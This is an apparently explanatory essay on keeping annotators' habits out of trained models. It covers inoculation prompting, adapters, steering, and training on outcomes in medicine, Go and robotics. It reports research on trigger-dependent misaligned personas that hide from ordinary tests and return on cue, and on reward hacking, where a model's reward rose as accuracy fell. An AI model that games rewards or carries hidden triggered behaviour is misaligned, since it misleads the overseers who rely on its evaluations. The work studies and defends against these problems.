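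To catch cheating, the researchers ran each program on two more tests the model hadn't seen. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though it was trained only on solutions that cheated. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much worse.

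To choose an instruction, Wichers and colleagues give each candidate to the model before training and measure how often the model shows the habit. The candidate that elicits the habit most often is likely to work best. Across four settings, the correlation between this measure and how well the instruction later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The measure is only a rough guide, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the result. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

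### Why requesting a habit might keep it out

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model most where the examples surprise it. Behavioural cloning raises the log-probability of each token in the answer. A language model first gives every possible token a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the token y that the annotator actually wrote,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y)$$

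The push on a token's score is therefore close to 1 if the model gave the token a very low probability, and close to 0 if it gave the token a high one.

Suppose a model gives the first word of the annotators' praise a probability of 0.02. The training push toward that word is one minus its probability, or 0.98, so the model soon learns to praise. With an instruction to praise in the prompt, the probability might already be 0.9, and the push falls to 0.1. The instruction doesn't mention the diagnosis later in the answer. If the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.3 with or without the instruction, the push toward it stays at 0.7.

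*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this surprise in Qwen2.5-7B as the average loss per token (minus the log-probability) on answers written in an "evil" persona. Before training, the loss was 3.70 with no added prompt, 3.36 with prompts that requested the persona, and 3.83 with neutral prompts.

If the explanation is right, an instruction must also describe the habit to keep it out, and experiments mostly support this. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues prevented most of this with an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code, but not with a similarly worded one that didn't mention them. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong instructions reduced emergent misalignment in three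 models from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%, and that instructions requesting the trait worked better than placebos.

In a more direct test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using the prompt "You are Bob" during fine-tuning kept Spanish out about as well as an explicit instruction did, which was possible only because the model had already learned that Bob writes in Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the association doesn't always carry over fully.

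One result fits this explanation less well. None of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried made their Qwen model cheat before training, so the cheating should have stayed surprising, yet some of the instructions worked. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, but it may have learned to early in fine-tuning.

### Tying everything to the prompt

Some of the results have a less flattering explanation. A model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed phrase present during training, so removing the phrase weakens the skill as well as the habit.

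In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this in seven setups based on the two original papers. In most of them, training with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", also suppressed some of the traits in the data. Inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted traits along with unwanted ones. When the researchers replaced the single prompt with thousands of rephrasings, the wanted traits usually recovered, but the unwanted ones often did too.

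These experiments used small models and only one training run per condition. Riché and Warncke still think that when inoculation prompting works well, it works mainly because the instruction describes the habit. Grant and colleagues found support for this, since random and neutral prompts left 97% and 95% of the unwanted persona in place. But they also found that much of the persona left after inoculation disappeared when they changed the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), so some of what the model had learned was tied to the training context.

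### Habits that resist or return

Inoculation prompting is unreliable when no prompt can produce the habit. A model may refuse to show the habit, as when a safety-trained model won't write hate speech, or may not yet be capable of it. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that longer training can also weaken the protection, perhaps because the model's original understanding of the instruction fades.

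More worryingly, a habit can disappear from ordinary tests and return later. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary answers. When they asked the model its name in the same format as the 90 questions, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time.

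With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied widely between models. A different training instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. How easily a habit returns therefore depends heavily on the training instruction.

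Dubiński and colleagues found less of this problem when a model learned from answers it had written itself. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then looked for misbehaviour on other topics. With the training instruction present, 11.6% of answers were misaligned when the model had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Human demonstrations are also written by someone else, so training on them is probably more like training on another model's answers.

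A prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict whether it will bring a habit back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers put the model into an internal state close to its state during training, and that this closeness predicts their effect better than similarity in wording or meaning does. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Using an invented word as the cue doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the prompt or replacing the new word with English synonyms often still triggered the unwanted behaviour.

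Keeping a habit out of a model may not teach it anything better to do. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to maths problems and the model praised them. Inoculation made the model less likely to agree when a user was wrong. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of this task, the method rarely produced models that rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one. The original training data contained no examples of corrections. Similarly, a model inoculated against the doctors' habit of skipping the blood test would revert to whatever it did before fine-tuning, which might not be good medical practice.

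### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use an adapter, a set of added weights, instead of an instruction. They train one adapter on separate data that show only the habit. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real examples. Because the first adapter already supplies the habit, training pushes the second less strongly toward it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

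The adapter method only requires that a model can learn the habit, so it also works where prompts fail. In one test, the training answers were in French but encrypted with a cipher the model couldn't use on request. The aim was to teach French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the cipher out. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencrypted French.

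The habit was also harder to bring back with the basic adapter than with inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the usual inoculation instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. These prompts often revived the habit after inoculation prompting, but the researchers found no new triggers of this kind with the basic adapter. An adapter of the same size with random weights gave no protection, so the protection depends on the habit inside the adapter.

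On average, the basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that adjust the first adapter's strength kept more, but made the habit easier to trigger. The averages come from nine setups and have wide margins of error, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain. A developer also needs examples of the habit without the skill. These are easy to write when the habit is a courtesy, but harder to find when it is a bias that only shows up in expert decisions.

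### Showing the skill without the habit

Another remedy requires a small number of clean examples. If every training prompt requests the habit, the model never sees what to do when a prompt doesn't. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes *stratified inoculation prompting*. This method pairs examples confidently judged free of the habit with varied prompts, including neutral ones and ones that forbid the habit, and adds the inoculation instruction to all the other examples.

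In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. For example, in a run of 1,000 training steps with one example each, 50 clean examples would appear five times each, and the other 750 steps would use examples with the habit.

This reduced the habit under unrelated prompts more than ordinary inoculation did in all six setups, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. Repetition explains only part of the gain, because the results were worse when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples equally often but inoculated them too.

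Wrongly sorting examples with the habit as clean made the habit noticeably more common, while inoculating clean examples did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it. The sorting errors in these tests were random, though, and a person or program sorting real data might consistently miss subtle forms of the habit.

Stratified prompting doesn't stop the model from showing the habit on request. Replacing up to half of the inoculated answers with clean versions reduced this behavior roughly in proportion to the share replaced. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests the related idea of training an already inoculated model on its own clean answers with the inoculation prompt restored.

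### Rewriting the answers

A developer who can produce clean versions of the answers may not need inoculation. Tan and colleagues mention work by Jiang and colleagues (2025) on using language models to rewrite training data. For the answers in all-caps Spanish, this would mean translating them into English and keeping the capitals.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models entirely on clean answers to the same requests, which gives an idea of what perfect rewriting could achieve. These models showed the habit less often across unrelated prompts than models trained with stratified prompting, and kept slightly more of the wanted trait. Under the standard prompt, the two methods suppressed the habit about equally well.

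Real rewriting would be less precise, because the model doing it could add habits of its own, such as the overused words that Juzek and Ward counted, or remove an unusual detail that was part of the expert's skill. Rewriting can delete something a habit added, such as a compliment, but it can't restore information a habit left out, such as the result of a blood test the doctor never ordered.

### Steering the model during training

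*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the model's internal activity. Grant and colleagues compared it with inoculation prompting. To find the direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a trait, they record the activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that show its opposite, average each set, and subtract. During fine-tuning, they add the resulting list of numbers v to the activity h at one layer:

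$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v$$

The number ε sets the strength. After training, they stop adding v.

The table shows results for the "evil" persona. For the first two rows, the training data was written entirely in capitals, which stood in for a harmless trait the model should keep. Grant and colleagues chose the strengths so that both methods preserved about half of the capitals. The last row is for models that already had a strong "evil" persona before this training.

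| | No protection | Inoculation prompts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona score after training (0–100) | 91.9 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Letters in capitals | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Effect on a persona the model already had, compared with no protection | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |

Steering can therefore remove a habit a model already has, while inoculation prompts mostly prevent a new one. These runs alternated between three prompts. A single fixed prompt gave stronger protection and slightly reduced an existing habit, but it also blocked the capitals.

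The two methods seem to work differently. At the strength used here, steering raised the average loss on the persona's answers from 3.70 to 3.97, so it can't work by making them less surprising. With v added, the model shows more of the trait than the examples do, so training pushes the trait down, and it stays lower after v is removed. Grant and colleagues measured this reversal in the training signal, but it explains only part of the protection. When they removed the part of the signal along the trait's direction, steering still helped, but less.

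One of the inoculation researchers suggested a similar explanation for prompts in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the two original papers. The researcher argues that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour. Grant and colleagues' measurements fit reduced surprise better, because the prompts brought the push towards the persona close to zero without reversing it.

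Neither method is better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompts reduced the persona score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. Steering did little to stop Qwen2.5-7B from learning to make up facts. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, but developers who fine-tune a commercial model through an online service can usually change only the training examples.

### Planted habits and real ones

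In most of these experiments, researchers planted the habit by translating answers, capitalising them or asking a model to write them in a persona, which makes success easy to measure. But annotators' habits are often fainter and mixed in with several others, even though models can learn them well enough to recognise who wrote a question.

The test closest to real people's habits uses replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's opinions. Wichers and colleagues selected about 24,000 exchanges with replies that were both persuasive and toxic, then trained a model to write such replies. Four of the five instructions they tried, including "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", made the trained model less toxic than a comparison model that was only told to be respectful when in use. The same four also made it slightly more persuasive, as judged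 by a language model.

Riché and Warncke's version of the experiment gave a less clear result. Inoculation prompts reduced toxicity the most on average, but irrelevant prompts reduced it too, so part of the benefit may have come from changing the prompt between training and use. Fine-tuning also made their model less persuasive, whereas it had made the model in the original experiment more persuasive.

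The researchers had selected the replies for toxicity, and the people who wrote them weren't annotators. Rudeness is also easy to describe, and most models can produce it on request. An annotator's tendency to make the correct option longer than the others would be a harder test, because someone would have to notice the pattern before writing an instruction for it.

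## Checking demonstrations against outcomes

Inoculation prompting requires someone to notice a habit first. Checking demonstrations against outcomes can reveal habits that nobody has noticed, even ones that every expert shares, because whether a scan shows a clot doesn't depend on what the doctors expected.

Suppose several experts estimate each patient's risk. Expert j's estimate for case i is the truth t plus an error b that all the experts share and a personal error e. The outcome o is the truth plus luck, n:

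$$y_{ij} = t_i + b_i + e_{ij} \qquad\qquad o_i = t_i + n_i$$

Averaging many experts' estimates removes their personal errors but leaves t + b. The average outcome of many similar cases is close to t, because luck averages out. Subtracting it from the experts' average gives the shared error, b. This takes a lot of data, because each patient either has a clot or doesn't. Telling a 7% risk from an 11% risk takes several hundred patients in each group.

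### Knee pain that the grades missed

Radiologists usually grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on signs such as bony growths and a narrowed joint. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* reports that reliability between graders ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 in different studies. But even perfect agreement would not make the scale a good guide to pain, because some knees with a grade of 0 hurt badly and some with a grade of 4 hardly hurt.

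In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose knees radiologists grade the same. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grading scale misses. In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested the second explanation by training a neural network on patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades.

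The network learned from 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The researchers tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 other people. It predicted each knee's pain score from the image alone, on a scale from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained after adjusting for the grade or for the network's prediction.

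| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain and the network for 43%. The X-rays contained signs related to pain that the grades left out, and these signs were more common in Black patients' knees. Researchers had developed the grading scale decades earlier in white British populations, so radiologists could all apply it correctly and still miss the same signs.

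The researchers checked several other explanations for the network's advantage. The advantage remained when they sorted the network's predictions into five levels to match the five grades. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial and socioeconomic group, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race.

The results also depended on which patients supplied the outcomes. Networks trained on diverse data reduced the racial difference 4.9 times as much as the grades did, on average. Networks trained on the same amount of data without any Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much.

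Nobody knows exactly what the 2021 network detected. The grade and other features that radiologists commonly record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions. It may have detected soft-tissue damage. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer cartilage and meniscus damage, which doctors normally assess by MRI, from ordinary X-rays. Most of the variance in pain scores remains unexplained, since the 2021 network accounted for 16% of it, compared with 10% for the grades.

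Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, obtained a similar figure, 14%, from over 50,000 X-rays. Their network identified 404 of the 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But a similar model with a slightly different pain cut-off wrongly flagged 39% of the less painful knees, which makes that result less impressive. Their X-rays came from the same project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so their study isn't an independent check.

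A later result from the same X-rays gives reason for caution. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained networks on them to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks' AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Hill and colleagues' AUC for extreme pain had been 0.78. A knee X-ray can't show what someone eats or drinks, so the networks must have used other patterns that correlated with it. Healthcare in Europe quotes Brandon Hill, who worked on both studies, as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

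Training on outcomes can therefore cause the same confusion as the brake light. The 2021 researchers looked for this and found no sign that their network relied on image artefacts or on one clinic's X-rays. A test on patients from outside the project would be more convincing.

### Playing Go without human games

In Go, the outcome is who wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from its rules alone. It started with a network that played at random. Before each move, a search program guided by the network explored possible continuations 1,600 times and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then taught the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

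"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" compared two networks of the same design, one trained through self-play and the other on games between human amateurs. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, and the self-trained network predicted 49.0%. But when each network guided a search, the self-trained player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. Accuracy at predicting experts is therefore a poor measure of skill, since a model also gains accuracy by predicting the experts' habits and mistakes.

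The self-trained network may also have been better at judging positions. In the paper's results table, its error in predicting the winners of professional games is 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. However, the main text says the human-trained network was better at this.

The demonstrators in this comparison were amateurs, so a network trained on professional games might have played better. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of human data either.

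AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences. Since it never saw a human game, these sequences probably reflect skill and not just convention. It later came to play some variations unknown to professionals more often than the standard ones. This doesn't prove that the standard ones were worse, because two sequences can be equally good.

### Imitating first, then improving

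Learning from random play took 4.9 million games in three days. A physical robot can't practise that much, and one that moved at random would almost never fold a shirt, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore usually start with behavioural cloning, which gives the robot a reasonable policy, and then improve that policy with reinforcement learning.

The second stage raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. What to expect comes from a *value function*, V(s), which estimates the total future reward from situation s under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action compares what followed with that estimate:

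$$A(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N})\big] - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward at each step, and N is the number of steps before the value function is evaluated again. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it finishes folding a shirt, and the value function predicts 40 more steps, so V is −40. The robot grasps a corner well, and ten steps later V is −25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the grasp saved five steps. If the corner had slipped and V had been −38, the advantage would have been −8.

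The simplest way to use these numbers is to adapt the behavioural cloning objective. The program records its own attempts and multiplies each log-probability by the advantage:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i A(s_i,a_i)\,\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Behavior cloning amounts to setting every action's advantage, A, to 1. With real advantages, training makes a good grasp more likely and a slip less likely, even if people often slip in the same way.

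Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a version of this recipe to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their employer, Physical Intelligence, says the robots learn first from demonstrations, then from coaching with corrections, and then from practice.

The robot's model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks. For each new task it trained on further demonstrations, then made its own attempts, sometimes with a human operator who took over when it went wrong. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function learned from these marks to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure.

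The type of model that Amin and colleagues used doesn't readily provide the log-probabilities in the formula above. They instead trained the model on all the data, adding "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to its input for each action. When the robot is in use, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". Like inoculation prompting, this method keeps the flawed examples and labels them, but the labels come from results, so nobody has to describe the flaw.

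The practised robot completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as a version that had learned the task only from demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised its output by 50% without any human corrections. Box assembly needed more data. Output fell after the first round of practice and reached about double the starting level after the second.

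In another test, Amin and colleagues targeted one mistake by laying out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that training on outcomes can remove a particular fault, though the fault may not have come from the demonstrators. The speed gains are more relevant to human habits, because the reward penalises every unnecessary step, including pauses that the operators always made.

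Checking outcomes still did not filter out some human habits. Amin and colleagues labelled every correction "positive", assuming that an expert's corrections are always good, and gave the demonstrations for each task the same label. People also judged success, so any preference the judges shared became part of the outcome.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

In most professions, experts decide which outcomes anyone sees. For example, doctors find out whether a patient has a blood clot mainly by scanning, and they scan the patients they are worried about.

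Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 100 of them have a swollen leg, which the records omit. Of those 100 patients, 20 have clots, as do 9 of the other 900. If doctors scan only the patients with swollen legs, and scan all of them, a program trained on the scan results learns a risk of 20% for everyone with this record. The true risk is 2.9%, so the program would recommend far too many scans.

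Counting patients without a scan as healthy creates the opposite error. The estimated risk falls to 2%, and for a group that doctors never scan it falls to zero. A program trained this way would learn not to scan that group either, because the data would seem to show that its members have no risk.

The same problem complicates the prostate cancer example. Doctors found more clots per scan in these patients, but perhaps they scanned only those who looked especially ill. The nearly identical scan rates make this less likely but don't rule it out. Following every patient for 30 days, as Ly and colleagues did, catches some missed clots, but only if the patient comes back and someone tests for one. Scanning a random sample of the patients doctors would have sent home would settle the question, but it would expose those patients to radiation and false alarms.

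The knee project avoided most of this problem because it took X-rays and asked about pain at scheduled visits, whatever a doctor thought of the knee. Even so, 10% of participants missed the one-year visit and 35% missed the eight-year visit. If people in severe pain were more likely to miss visits, the data would understate participants' pain.

Records also omit the results of actions that nobody took. If surgeons chose patients by severe pain and the network's prediction, instead of severe pain and the grade, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The X-rays and pain scores can't show whether those extra operations would help, whereas a robot or a Go program can try the alternative and observe the result.

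### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Even a complete outcome can be a bad target. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites an algorithm for allocating health resources, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which using health costs as a measure could disadvantage Black patients. Costs reflect who receives care as well as who needs it. If a hospital spends less on one group of patients than on another that is equally sick, a program that predicts costs will rate the first group as healthier, repeating the bias that the outcome was supposed to expose.

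Reinforcement learning makes such flaws worse because it searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a program earns a reward whenever a patient has no embolism diagnosed within 30 days. It could do well by preventing clots or by discouraging testing for them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model whose reward rose for 1,302 training steps while its accuracy fell. One remedy it gives for a reward with several parts is to make the reward depend on the answer being correct, which works only where a program can check the answer.

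### The penalty for departing from human behaviour

A more general safeguard is to penalise the new policy for straying from a *reference policy*, often the one learned from people. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Amin and colleagues note, the solution has a simple form:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

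The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its advantage, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. An action that people almost never take therefore becomes common only if its measured advantage is very large. Tricks that exploit a flawed measure are often actions of this kind.

The same formula preserves habits. Suppose doctors skip the blood test 80% of the time, order it 19.99% of the time, and game the measure 0.01% of the time. Ordering the test scores 1 point higher than skipping it, and gaming the measure scores 3 points higher than skipping it, although it helps nobody.

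| Strength of penalty (β) | Skip the test (habit) | Order the test (better) | Game the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 64% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 39% | 58% |

A strong penalty prevents the trick but leaves the habit in place most of the time. When the penalty is weak enough to almost eliminate the habit, the trick dominates. No setting in the table removes both, because the formula uses only an action's popularity among people and its measured score. Neither shows whether an action is unpopular because it is a trick or because doctors share a bias against it.

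Under this formula, if people choose a habit four times as often as a better action, the better action becomes more likely than the habit only when its advantage exceeds the habit's by more than β log 4, or about 1.4β. Actions with equal advantages keep the proportions that people gave them, so free choices such as wording stay the same. This is usually harmless and may help people understand what the program is doing.

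Amin and colleagues don't apply this penalty directly, but their labels are based on a closely related result. They control the trade-off by changing how large an advantage an action needs to count as "positive". Their reference policy is a mixture of human behaviour and earlier versions of the robot's own policy, so the human share can shrink as the robot practises. AlphaGo Zero needed no such protection because it was trained to win under the rules, which was also the whole goal, so it couldn't score well without achieving that goal.

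### When results come late or never

Some outcomes take years to observe. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict which knees would get worse within 12 months. Their AUCs were 0.58 and 0.60, and both concluded that their decision was virtually random for most pairs of knees. A model trained to imitate them would mostly reproduce their guesses. A model trained on what happened to the knees might do better, but its developers would have to wait a year for each new result.

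Old records avoid the wait, but if hospitals have since changed how they treat a disease, the program will learn which decisions used to work. Another option is to use an earlier sign of the eventual result. A value function does this when it scores a half-folded shirt or an unfinished game of Go, because it has learned from thousands of finished attempts how such situations end. Without finished cases to learn from, choosing the early sign is another expert judgment, and the experts may share a bias about it.

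Other judgments cannot be checked against a later outcome. A psychiatrist's reply to a distressed patient, for example, may have no effect that anyone could measure separately from the rest of the patient's life. Neither Goldberg's models of judges nor goals inferred from behaviour can provide a standard for checking such replies. Developers can ask new raters to judge them, ideally raters with different training from the first group, but this would not detect a bias that both groups share.
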